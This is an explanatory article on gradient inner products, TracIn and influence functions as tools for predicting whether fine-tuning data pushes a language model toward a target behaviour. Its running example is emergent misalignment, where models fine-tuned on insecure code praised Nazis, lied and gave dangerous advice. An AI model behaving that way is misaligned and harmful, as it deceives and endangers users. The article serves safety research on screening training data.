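# Using gradient inner products to test whether fine-tuning data pushes a model toward a target behaviour

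## What does it mean for a dataset to push a model toward a behaviour?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller dataset, usually to teach it a task or a style of answering. It can also change how the model responds to questions unrelated to that dataset. A gradient inner product test estimates whether training on a given dataset, the *candidate data*, makes a particular behaviour more likely. That behaviour, such as giving harmful advice, is the *target behaviour*. The test compares two directions in which the model's internal numbers could move: the direction in which training on the candidate data moves them, and the direction that would make the target behaviour more likely. If the two roughly agree, the data pushes toward the behaviour, at least at that point in training and for a small enough move, but it is difficult to conclude more than that.

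### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

The standard example comes from Jan Betley and colleagues, who in 2025 fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contains a security vulnerability. The users never ask for vulnerable code, and the assistant never warns them about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that, on questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about factual matters and gave dangerous medical advice. This is called *emergent misalignment*, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Its frequency depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives Betley's figures as 20% of answers on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48.

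Training on thousands of pieces of code might change a model whether or not the code is vulnerable, so Betley and colleagues made two further datasets. The *secure* set pairs coding requests with sound code. The *educational-insecure* set keeps the vulnerable answers but rewrites the requests so the user asks for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class. Neither set produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The secure set is a *control dataset*, meaning data that resembles the candidate data in format, length and topic but lacks the suspected property.

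It is unclear how closely the secure set matches the insecure one. Dubiński and colleagues describe it as secure answers to the same user prompts. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, report that the two sets share less than 5% of their prompts. If so, some of the difference between them could come from the prompts rather than the answers. An OpenAI study rules out this explanation for the behavioural result, at least. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated both correct and insecure answers to the original prompts, and only the insecure answers misaligned GPT-4o.

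The effect also varies from model to model. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on the insecure code and found an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight standard questions. The data still affected their separate measure of discriminatory answers, on which the models moved on average 18% of the way from their starting rate to the worst possible one.

Reading a dataset is a poor way to tell what behaviour it will push a model toward. Wang and colleagues produced the same broad misalignment with incorrect advice in eight other fields, including car maintenance and personal finance, and subtly wrong answers misaligned the model slightly more than cartoonishly wrong ones. Data with no harmful content can also misalign a model. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which a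 "student" model became misaligned after training on number sequences written by a misaligned "teacher" model. In the paper's own experiments, misalignment spread more strongly to prompts that shared the training data's task than to prompts that shared its topic, so a model that learned to tutor badly in medicine was likely to tutor badly in finance as well.

### Parameters, losses and gradient steps

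A language model contains a very long list of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*. This list is a vector, $\theta$, which we can picture as a point that training moves through a space with one dimension per parameter.

The *loss* measures how badly the model does on an example. In fine-tuning on conversations, it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the example's answer, averaged over those tokens. So if the loss on an insecure-code example falls, the vulnerable answer has become more probable.

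The *gradient* of the loss, $\nabla L(\theta)$, is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter goes up. Taken together the slopes form an arrow that points in the direction of steepest increase. Training wants the loss to fall, so a plain gradient step goes the opposite way:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ is the *learning rate*, a small number that scales the step. The *training gradient* is the gradient of the training loss on one example, or its mean over a dataset. A fine-tuning run consists of many steps, each on a small batch of examples. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives a typical recipe for the insecure-code data, with a learning rate of 0.0002 and one pass through about 6,000 examples at sixteen per step, or roughly 375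 steps.

Those runs used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small addition to them, called the *adapter*. LoRA replaces a large weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$ (up to a constant factor), where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices, and trains only $B$ and $A$. A square matrix with 5,120 rows has about 26 million entries, while the two thin matrices at rank 16 have 163,840 between them. A gradient taken with respect to the adapter has one slope per adapter entry, so any comparison of such gradients happens in that smaller space.

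To compute a gradient for the target behaviour, we first define a loss for it. A simple choice is the cross-entropy on a harmful answer to a medical question, which falls as the harmful answer becomes more probable. The gradient of such a loss is the *target gradient*.

### Two arrows on a sheet of paper

Imagine a model with only two parameters, so that the model is a dot on a sheet of paper. From the dot, draw one arrow in the direction in which a plain gradient step on the candidate data moves it, and another in the direction that lowers the target loss fastest. (Each arrow is a gradient with its sign flipped. The two flips cancel, so comparing the arrows gives the same result as comparing the gradients themselves.)

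Suppose the behaviour arrow is the vector (1, 2), one unit right and two units up, and the data arrow is (2, 1). To get their *dot product*, we multiply matching entries and add the results, which gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. When the arrows are a training gradient and a target gradient, the dot product is called the *gradient inner product*. Dividing it by the product of the arrows' lengths gives the *cosine similarity*, a number between −1 and 1 that depends only on the arrows' directions.

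| Data arrow | Dot product with (1, 2) | Cosine | A small step on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 4 | 0.8 | favours the behaviour |
| (−2, −1) | −4 | −0.8 | works against it |
| (2, −1) | 0 | 0 | does neither, to a first approximation |
| (20, 10) | 40 | 0.8 | favours it, ten times as strongly |

The data arrow (2, −1) is as long as (2, 1), so training on that data moves the model just as far, but at a right angle to the direction of the target behaviour.

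Real models have so many dimensions that two random directions are almost exactly perpendicular. Nadaf measured a cosine of about 0.000003 between a random direction and a gradient for broad misalignment, and roughly 0.02 between that gradient and update directions from real text. The second cosine is thousands of times larger than the first, even though two arrows drawn on paper with a cosine of 0.02 would look perpendicular. However, this difference is a much weaker finding than it sounds.

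### Three claims that sound alike

"The data pushes the model toward the behaviour" can mean at least three things.

1. **Overlap.** The training gradient and the target gradient have a positive inner product, perhaps a larger one than the control dataset gives.
2. **One step.** A single small update on the candidate data makes the target behaviour more likely.
3. **Full run.** Fine-tuning on the candidate data causes the behaviour: the finished model shows more of it than it would have shown after the same training on a control dataset, or after no training.

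If a plain gradient step is short enough, positive overlap guarantees that the target loss falls. But real training rarely uses plain steps. The popular optimiser Adam rescales each parameter's slope separately, and its first step keeps little more than the signs. If the data arrow is (3, −1) and the behaviour arrow is still (1, 2), their dot product is 1, so a plain step favours the behaviour. Keeping only the signs changes the data arrow to (1, −1) and the dot product to −1, which reverses the prediction even though the data and the model are the same.

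The target loss can also fall without a visible change in the model's behaviour. A harmful sentence can become ten times as probable and still be so improbable that nobody ever sees the model write it.

A claim about a full training run needs more support than a claim about one step. Gradients change as the model's parameters change, so a gradient that is accurate at the start may be badly out of date two hundred steps later. The full-run claim is also about the difference between two training runs, one of which a gradient calculation never performs.

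Nadaf's preprint, which covers a single model with 14 billion parameters, contains a case where some of these claims hold and others don't. For each of a set of questions unrelated to the training data, Nadaf took the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer of similar length, and called the difference a margin. Nadaf then computed the inner product between the gradient of this margin and the direction of Adam's first step on each of several datasets. Every direction that came from real text had a positive cosine with the margin gradient. The cosine was 0.0192 for insecure code, 0.0233 for ordinary benign chat, and 0.0316 for insecure code with the link between request and answer destroyed. Judged by positive overlap alone, benign chat would therefore seem to push the model toward misalignment more than insecure code does.

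The comparison between insecure and educational code is fairer, since the code in the answers is identical. The first step on insecure code raised the margin more than the first step on educational code did in 69% of 75 groups of prompts. The average difference was small, about 7% of the push that both datasets share. So a one-step claim holds as a comparison: insecure code pushes the model toward the behaviour more than educational code does.

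After 375 steps, the models' behaviour had not changed as predicted. Nadaf sampled 400 free answers from each fine-tuned model and had another model judge them. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for those trained on educational code, so any difference is in the opposite direction to the one expected. The margin did change roughly as predicted from the first step, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80 across groups of prompts. But much of that correlation arises because some prompts are easy to move whatever the data, and the margin also rose on average after training on educational code.

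The reversed order is weak evidence, because the rates were low and only one model was tested. But the experiment does seem to show that a real difference at the first step need not lead to a difference in what the trained model says. The size of the overlap was also a poor guide. Nadaf examined three published models that are broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. The cosine between their total weight change and the margin gradient was five to seven times smaller than the cosine for a first step on insecure code.

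The full-run claim also depends on the prompts used to test the model. Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 models that they had fine-tuned on the educational-insecure data. On the standard questions, misalignment was near zero, as in the original study. When they wrapped the same questions in a note about preparing materials for a class, the rate rose to 7.1%, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

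### Why not just fine-tune and look?

If the claim that matters is about the full training run, the natural experiment is to fine-tune the model and measure what it does. This is usually the better choice for one dataset and one behaviour, because training an adapter for 375 steps takes modest compute and lets us measure the effect that the gradient only estimates.

Retraining becomes less practical when one wants to know *which* examples are responsible. The direct method is to leave out one example, retrain, measure the behaviour, and repeat for every example. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, point out that this requires training one model per example. For the insecure-code data that means 6,000 fine-tuning runs, and more if one repeats them with different random seeds, since the seed can considerably change an example's influence.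 With gradients, one can score every example without retraining. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, computed compressed gradients for all 939,343 examples of a public fine-tuning dataset in about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors. They reduced the computation by using a small model (0.6 billion parameters) and only its last four blocks of layers. They also compared the gradients of the insecure and secure code examples, before and after fine-tuning.

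A ranking of single examples doesn't necessarily show how the whole dataset affects the model, though. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that related examples can have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects. For example, removing one of 6,000 vulnerable snippets may barely change the model, even if removing all of them would change it substantially.

Another use is screening data before training. Reddy and colleagues suggest checking a newly collected dataset, of tool use for example, before merging it into a larger training mixture. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) benchmarks this kind of prediction on 32 datasets, half of which are real training corpora with bad behaviour mixed in at controlled fractions. Having a filter or another language model read the data takes less compute, but Reddy and colleagues argue that this works poorly when the damaging examples look benign.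 The case for gradients is weaker when the data is openly bad. In retraining experiments, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*) found that a plain harmfulness score, which needs no access to the model's internals, could also identify the examples that matter.

Fine-tuning a model and checking its behaviour can also miss effects of the data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they used a system prompt to request the answer as a Python string, 25% were misaligned. A gradient test can miss behaviour in the same way, because the target gradient covers only the prompts and answers that someone thought to include.

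## Why does a gradient inner product predict a change in behaviour?

If we know the slope of the target loss and how a training step moves the model, we can use calculus to estimate how much the loss will change on the prompts and answers that the target gradient covers. The estimate is rough because the slope changes during the step, and a long enough step can raise a loss that was falling at the start.

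### One plain gradient step

Write $g$ for the training gradient, $b$ for the target gradient and $L_b$ for the target loss. A plain step moves the parameters by $-\eta g$. If the target loss were a flat ramp, its change would be the slope times the move, or $-\eta\, g \cdot b$. Real losses bend, and the *Hessian* $H$ describes the bending: it is a square matrix that records how fast each slope changes as each parameter changes. Adding the bend to the ramp gives the second-order Taylor expansion:

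$$L_b(\theta - \eta g) - L_b(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g \cdot b + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g^\top H g$$

The quantity $g^\top H g$ is the curvature of the target loss along $g$ multiplied by the squared length of $g$. It is positive where the loss curves upward in that direction.

Since both $g$ and $b$ are gradients of losses, a positive $g \cdot b$ favours the behaviour. (Anyone who differentiates the log-probability of a harmful answer, rather than its loss, has to flip the sign.)

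Suppose a model has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, both at zero, and the target loss is $x - y + 5x^2 + 5y^2$. The target loss has gradient $b = (1, -1)$ at that point, and its Hessian $H$ is 10 times the identity matrix. If the training gradient is $g = (2, 1)$, the inner product is $2 - 1 = 1$ and $g^\top H g$ is $10 \times (4 + 1) = 50$. A gradient descent step of size $\eta$ on the training loss therefore changes the target loss by $-\eta + 25\eta^2$.

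| Learning rate | Predicted from the inner product | With curvature | Change divided by learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.001 | −0.000975 | −0.975 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.0075 | −0.75 |
| 0.04 | −0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.15 | +1.5 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the inner product correctly predicts that the loss will fall, but overstates the fall by a third. At 0.1, it still predicts a fall, but the loss rises because the step carries the model too far past the lowest point on its path.

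The sign flips at a learning rate of $\eta = 2\, g \cdot b \,/\, g^\top H g$, which is 0.04 here. The target gradient $b$ appears only in the numerator, so the sign flips at a lower learning rate when $g$ and $b$ overlap less. Their cosine similarity in the example is about 0.32. If it were 0.02, which is closer to what Nadaf measured in a real model, and everything else stayed the same, the sign would flip at about 0.0025. A small positive score is therefore less reliable than a large one, even if it is distinguishable from noise.

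Experiments suggest that curvature matters little for single updates to a language model. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) moved pretraining checkpoints forwards and backwards along their next real weight update and plotted the loss on 1,000 individual tokens. Most of the curves were close to straight lines near the update. After the point in pretraining at which the loss starts to fall much more slowly, the correlation between the actual change in loss and the first-order prediction was close to 1.0. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) describes a similar calculation with an added curvature term, which had limited impact for individual data points.

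Both results come from studies of training dynamics rather than from fine-tuning on suspect data. There is some reason to expect the approximation to be no worse in fine-tuning, since fine-tuning usually moves the parameters only a little. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) uses a first-order expansion around the pretrained model for a whole fine-tuning run, which requires a much stronger assumption than the one-step formula does.

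### Adding up the steps: TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) extends the one-step formula to whole training runs. It starts with an idealised procedure that trains on one example at a time, measures the target loss before and after every step, and credits each change to the example used in that step.

Suppose training uses example A, then B, then A again, and the target loss goes from 2.0 to 1.7, up to 1.8, and down to 1.5. A's score is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and B's is −0.1. The scores add up to 0.5, the total fall in the loss. This holds for any run, because each intermediate loss is added once and subtracted once. Pruthi and colleagues call examples with positive scores *proponents* and those with negative scores *opponents*. If the target loss is the loss on a harmful answer, a proponent is an example that made the harmful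 answer more likely.

The ideal version is impractical. It requires the target prompts to exist before training starts, and it requires training on one example at a time, whereas real training uses batches. Dividing a batch's effect equally among its members would be a poor fix, as Hammoudeh and Lowd point out, because helpful and harmful examples in the same batch would get the same score. The first-order formula solves this problem. A batch gradient is the mean of its examples' gradients, so its inner product with the target gradient splits into one share per example. Writing $z$ for the training example, $z'$ for the target example, $\theta_t$ for the parameters before step $t$ and $n$ for the batch size, this gives

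$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t:\, z \in \text{batch } t} \eta_t \, \nabla L(z; \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z'; \theta_t)$$

This still requires the parameters at every step. The practical version, *TracInCP*, uses only saved checkpoints, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_k$:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \nabla L(z; \theta_i) \cdot \nabla L(z'; \theta_i)$$

The checkpoint formula assumes that training visits each example exactly once between consecutive checkpoints, that the learning rate stays constant over that interval, and that the gradient at the checkpoint approximates the gradient when the example was used reasonably well. It also assumes that the optimiser takes plain gradient steps. Pruthi and colleagues expected the formula to keep its form under other optimisers, but Hammoudeh and Lowd think that momentum or Adam would require substantial changes.

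The first assumption fits image classifiers trained for hundreds of passes better than fine-tuning. A run like the 375-step one on insecure code visits each example only once. If we save five checkpoints during that pass and apply the formula, we count each visit about five times. This is fine if we only want to rank the examples, but the scores no longer add up to the fall in the target loss.

Using checkpoints also has advantages. TracInCP gives identical training examples the same score, whereas their ideal scores can differ by up to several orders of magnitude, according to Hammoudeh and Lowd, merely because training used them at different times. TracInCP can also score an example that was never in the training set. The score then estimates the effect the example would have had if training had used it at each checkpoint. Screening new candidate data relies on this interpretation.

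TracIn does not estimate what would happen if we removed an example and retrained. If a dataset contains two copies of an example that teaches the target behaviour, both get a high score, even though removing one may change almost nothing. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage over methods that imitate deletion, because the copies are influential together. It is a drawback when deciding which examples to filter out, because deleting a single high-scoring example may not help.

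### What the 2020 experiments tested

Pruthi and colleagues evaluated TracIn mainly on finding mislabelled images. They changed the labels on 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, giving each image the incorrect label that a correctly trained model rated most likely. They then trained a network on the corrupted set and ranked the images by *self-influence*, the TracInCP score of an example on itself. A mislabelled image should score high because little else in the dataset helps the model predict its label.

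Inspecting the top 20% of TracIn's ranking recovered more than 80% of the mislabelled images, while influence functions and representer points recovered less than half. TracIn also did better on MNIST's handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, weighting all the checkpoints equally instead of by learning rate made little difference.

These results support the present use less than they appear to. When an example is scored against itself, the inner product is $g \cdot g$, the squared length of its gradient, which can't be negative and doesn't involve the angle between two different gradients. The main experiment therefore shows that a long gradient is a good indicator of a wrong label, but it is little evidence about whether the inner product of two *different* gradients predicts how training on one example affects another.

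The paper does include examples of the latter kind. For a network trained on ImageNet, the strongest proponents of a test image were mostly images with the same label, and the opponents of a church image included images of castles. For a text classifier, the top three opponents of an article about a Spanish prime minister were articles about artists, two of whom had also been politicians and one of whom was a politician's son. Pruthi and colleagues present these as illustrations rather than as an evaluation. They also had to remove misclassified training examples from the lists, because such examples have large gradients and appear as strong proponents or opponents of many unrelated test cases.

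### From one example to a whole dataset

A score for one training example and one target prompt is a long way from a claim about a dataset. Fortunately, the inner product is linear, which makes the step to datasets short. If the candidate data has $N$ examples with gradients $g_i$, and the target behaviour has $M$ prompts with gradients $b_j$, then

$$\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_i\Big) \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_j b_j\Big) = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_i \sum_j g_i \cdot b_j$$

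The inner product of the two mean gradients equals the mean of all the pairwise inner products. With 6,000 training examples and 75 prompts there are 450,000 pairs, but we can get their mean from a single inner product.

*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024) extends TracIn to datasets in this way, but sums over the pairs instead of averaging. A sum grows with the size of the dataset, so a large, weakly relevant dataset can score higher than a small one with a stronger effect per example. A mean is a better test of whether a *kind* of data encourages the behaviour.

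One experiment compared TracIn's dataset scores with the results of retraining. A 3-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on a mixture of only four small datasets, then retrained with one dataset left out at a time and the number of training steps kept fixed. The target task was to name the number after a given number, in digits. Two of the datasets taught that task, one with answers in digits and one with answers in words, and the other two taught an unrelated task in the same two formats. In retraining, the digits version of the target task mattered most, followed by the words version. TracIn ranked both relevant datasets above both irrelevant ones, but it put the words version first by a wide margin. It made the same mistake on a second set of tasks.

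Averaging also discards information. Suppose that 90 of 100 training examples have an inner product of −1 with the target gradient and the other ten have +12. The mean is +0.3, which correctly predicts that a small step on the whole dataset favours the behaviour. But the mean doesn't show that removing those ten examples would reverse the result. Likewise, a mean of zero can come from data unrelated to the behaviour or from two halves with large inner products of opposite sign.

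Opposing effects can also cancel among the prompts. A dataset could make harmful medical advice more likely and harmful financial advice less likely, and the mean target gradient would show neither effect. Effects also cancel within a single example, because its gradient is an average over the tokens of its answer. In the pretraining experiments on token losses, many of the losses conflicted, with an update improving the loss on some tokens and worsening it on others.

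Because gradients add, the parts of a training objective can be scored separately. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* for DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model on pairs of answers by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Their target was the set of answers that the finished model gave to held-out prompts, and they tested whether updates at earlier checkpoints moved the model toward those answers. On prompts from a different collection than the training data, the full objective had a positive score throughout, which hid a change in what each part contributed. Early in training, raising the probability of the preferred answers pushed the model toward the target, while lowering the probability of the rejected ones pushed it away, and later these effects reversed.

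The individual scores are therefore worth keeping as well as the mean. To see whether a few items account for most of the result, it is usually enough to compute one inner product per training example with the mean target gradient, and one per prompt with the mean training gradient. Nadaf reports this kind of summary, finding that insecure code outscored educational code in 69% of prompt groups, with the order reversed in nearly a third.

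Scores add up exactly only to first order. For a step on the mean of two examples, the curvature term is

$$\tfrac{1}{8}\eta^2 \left( g_1^\top H g_1 + 2\, g_1^\top H g_2 + g_2^\top H g_2 \right)$$

The middle part depends on both examples together. When steps are large enough for it to matter, the effect of a dataset is no longer the average of the effects its examples would have separately.

### Taking the step and measuring

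All of this can be checked directly, at the price of one update and a few evaluations. Pruthi and colleagues suggested the check in 2020, and for a fine-tuning dataset it goes like this:

1. Compute the mean training gradient $g$ and the target gradient $b$ at a checkpoint, and write down the predicted change, $-\eta\, g \cdot b$.
2. Measure the target loss on held-out prompts, meaning prompts that played no part in building $b$.
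3. Take the step $\theta - \eta g$ on a copy of the model and measure the same loss again.
4. Compare the measured change with the prediction, then repeat with several learning rates and with the control dataset.

If the prediction fails on held-out prompts, the step may have been too long for a first-order estimate, or $b$ may describe the particular prompts it came from better than it describes the behaviour. Measuring the loss on the original prompts too can distinguish these causes. If the prediction holds there but fails on the held-out prompts, the second is more likely.

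Repeating the step at smaller learning rates is a good test of the first. Halving the learning rate halves the inner-product term but quarters the curvature term, so the measured change divided by the learning rate should approach $-g \cdot b$. In the two-parameter example, where this limit is −1, the ratio goes from +1.5 to −0.75 to −0.975 as the learning rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001. In practice the learning rate can't be made arbitrarily small, because rounding error swamps very small changes. To check only whether the gradient code is correct, one can take a step forwards and an equal step backwards from the same point, then subtract the second change from the first, which cancels the curvature terms. At a learning rate of 0.1 the example gives 0.15 − 0.35 = −0.2, exactly twice the predicted −0.1, even though the forward step alone has the wrong sign.

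In published checks, the inner product has closely predicted the change in loss. Pruthi and colleagues trained a network on MNIST and compared the predicted and actual change in loss on 100 random test images at each training step. The correlation was 0.978, though the network had only 240,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Wang and colleagues tested language models by taking one plain gradient step at each of a series of checkpoints and measuring the change in loss on the finished model's answers to held-out prompts. For both DPO and PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method), the squared correlation between the inner product and the measured change was approximately 1. They note that small learning rates and gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, help keep the error small.

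It is better to report how often the predicted and measured changes agree in sign, and how close they are in size, than to look for a high correlation. In the two-parameter example at a learning rate of 0.1, curvature adds 0.25 to the target loss whatever $b$ is. Across prompts with different target gradients but this same curvature, the predicted and measured changes would correlate perfectly, yet the loss would rise wherever the predicted fall was smaller than 0.25.

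Wang and colleagues correlate predicted and measured changes across checkpoints. Gradients can be much larger at some checkpoints than at others, which makes the predicted and measured changes large or small together. Comparing candidate data with a control dataset requires detecting a difference at *one* checkpoint, and that difference may be small. In Nadaf's case, it was about 7% of the shared push. A formula could predict the large changes over training very well and still be too imprecise to detect such a small difference.

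A successful check of the one-step prediction also doesn't justify multiplying that prediction by the number of steps. Nadaf regressed the measured movement of the misalignment margin on the first-step score, which was based on Adam's first step rather than a plain gradient step, across groups of prompts at six points in training. The slope was 1.57 × 10⁻⁶ after 20 steps and 1.60 × 10⁻⁶ after 375. If every later step had repeated the first at a constant learning rate, the slope would have grown about nineteenfold between those two points. Instead, nearly all the movement that the first gradient could predict had happened by step 20.

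## Which score should be computed: a dot product, a cosine or an influence function?

The dot product $g \cdot b$ gives the first-order effect of one plain gradient step. Researchers use other scores to rank examples whose gradients have very different lengths, because real training usually uses Adam, and because the rest of the training data counteracts the effect of any single example. The table shows four scores for the training gradient $g = (2, 1)$ and the target gradient $b = (1, -1.5)$.

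| Score | Formula | What a positive value predicts | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | $g \cdot b$ | A small plain step lowers the target loss | 0.5 |
| Cosine similarity | $g \cdot b \,/\, (\lVert g \rVert \lVert b \rVert)$ | The same, but the size shows only how well the directions agree | 0.12 |
| Adam-adjusted product | $u \cdot b$, where $u$ is $g$ after Adam has rescaled it | A small Adam step lowers the target loss | −0.5 |
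| Influence function | $g^\top C^{-1} b$, where $C$ is the curvature of the training loss | Giving the data slightly more weight and training to convergence lowers the target loss | −1.3 |

The Adam value is for the first step of training, and the influence value is for a training loss that curves ten times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second. Two scores are positive and two are negative, even though all four use the same data, model and behaviour.

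### Long gradients and well-aligned gradients

Suppose the target gradient has length 1. Example A has a training gradient of length 10 and a cosine of 0.1 with the target gradient, so its dot product is 1.0. Example B has a training gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, so its dot product is 0.8. The dot product ranks A first, while cosine similarity ranks B first by a wide margin. A plain gradient step on A lowers the target loss more, but it also moves the model 9.95 units at right angles to the target gradient for every unit along it. A step on B moves the model 0.75 units at right angles for every unit along the target gradient.

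The dot product and cosine of a single pair of gradients have the same sign, because the cosine is the dot product divided by two positive lengths, but their averages over a dataset can differ in sign. If a dataset consists of B and a third example with length 10 and cosine −0.1, the mean dot product is −0.1 and the mean cosine is +0.35. A plain gradient step on the whole dataset would raise the target loss, so the mean cosine gives the wrong prediction. The cosine between the dataset's mean gradient and the target's mean gradient would have the right sign. "Average cosine similarity" could refer to either quantity, so it helps to check which one a paper reports.

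Gradient lengths vary partly because models have learnt some examples better than others. With cross-entropy, the error signal at the model's output is the gap between the correct token's probability and 1. This gap is 0.5 for a token with probability 0.5 but only 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99, so the second token's gradient tends to be far shorter. Gradient scores can therefore understate an example's importance once the model predicts it confidently, even if that example taught the model the behaviour in question. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call this the *low-loss penalty* in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*.

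They demonstrated the problem with a deliberately easy case. They trained image classifiers to distinguish frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 photographs, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled as aeroplanes. These classifiers labelled every new zero an aeroplane, whereas classifiers trained without the zeros were close to guessing. The added zeros were clearly responsible, but neither TracIn nor influence functions consistently ranked them among the five most influential examples. The zeros' training loss was generally several orders of magnitude lower than that of the photographs.

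The proposed fix is to scale every gradient to length one before comparing. Applied to the checkpoint version of TracIn, this gives *gradient aggregated similarity*, or GAS:

$$\text{GAS}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \frac{\nabla L(z; \theta_i) \cdot \nabla L(z'; \theta_i)}{\lVert \nabla L(z; \theta_i) \rVert \, \lVert \nabla L(z'; \theta_i) \rVert}$$

GAS sums the cosine similarity over checkpoints, weighted by learning rate. In the experiment with the zeros, it was the best of the methods tested, and the top five examples under all the rescaled scores were consistently zeros. Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested the scores on ordinary photographs, by removing the images that each score ranked highest for a given test image and retraining. Removing the images ranked highest by the rescaled scores did at least as much damage as removing those ranked highest by the original scores.

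This is good evidence for using cosine to trace a behaviour back to data the model has already learnt, but weaker evidence for using it to forecast the effect of new data. Further training on an example the model already predicts almost perfectly will change little, yet cosine gives that example as much weight as one the model predicts poorly.

### Allowing for Adam

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter: $m$, the average of recent slopes, and $v$, the average of their squares. It then moves each parameter by

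$$-\eta \, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step, after Adam's standard correction for starting both averages at zero, $m$ equals the slope and $\sqrt{v}$ equals its size, which is why only the signs survive. In the table's example, (2, 1) becomes (1, 1), and the score changes from 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

Isonuma and Titov pair each score with an optimiser: the dot product with plain gradient descent, cosine similarity with Adam, and influence functions with Newton's method, which divides by curvature. But their pairing for Adam treats it as dividing the whole gradient by its length. Adam divides each entry by a different number, which changes the gradient's direction, and cosine similarity doesn't account for that change.

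Adam does resemble cosine in one way, because the overall scale of the gradients barely affects it. If we multiply every loss by ten, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ both grow tenfold, so Adam takes almost exactly the same steps. So if we would train separately on the candidate data and a control dataset, a difference in the overall length of their gradients is weak evidence of how far Adam would move the model.

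After the first step, $\sqrt{v}$ reflects many earlier batches. If it is (4, 1) in our example, the rescaled gradient is (0.5, 1) and the score is −1. If it is (1, 4), the rescaled gradient is (2, 0.25) and the score is about +1.6. To compute the score, we therefore need the optimiser's running averages as well as the model's parameters, and published models usually don't include those averages.

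Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) address this in *LESS*, a method for choosing instruction-tuning data that resembles a few examples of a desired skill. The method works as follows:

1. Train a LoRA adapter briefly on a random 5% of the candidate data, saving a checkpoint and Adam's running averages after each pass.
2. At each checkpoint, compute every training example's gradient with respect to the adapter, and use the saved averages to convert it into the update Adam would make.
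3. Compute the ordinary gradient of the loss on each target example.
4. Compress both kinds of vector to 8,192 numbers by random projection, take their cosine, and add the results over checkpoints, weighted by learning rate.

The warm-up in step 1 also gives the adapter a usable gradient, because LoRA starts with the matrix $B$ at zero and the gradient for $A$ is exactly zero until $B$ changes. Xia and colleagues use cosine because the dot product would favour short examples. An answer's gradient is an average over its tokens, and its norm tends to be larger when the answer is short.

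LESS rescales only the training gradient, because Adam acts only on the training step. The target gradient measures the slope of the target loss, and rescaling it as well would give a similarity score that no longer predicts a change in loss.

### What an influence function adds

The scores so far estimate the effect of training steps. An *influence function* estimates how the final model would change if a training example were given slightly more weight. Koh and Liang (2017) brought the idea from statistics to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

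Suppose training has reached a minimum of the average loss, where the pushes from all the examples cancel. Now give one example a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. Its extra push moves the model away from the old minimum, and as the model moves, the average loss rises and pushes back. For a small movement $\delta$ the push back is $C\delta$, where $C$ is the Hessian of the training loss. The model settles where the forces balance:

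$$C\delta = -\varepsilon g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta = -\varepsilon\, C^{-1} g$$

The target loss then changes by $b \cdot \delta = -\varepsilon\, b^\top C^{-1} g$. A positive $b^\top C^{-1} g$ means that extra weight makes the behaviour more likely. Setting $\varepsilon$ to $-1/n$ estimates the effect of deleting one of $n$ examples.

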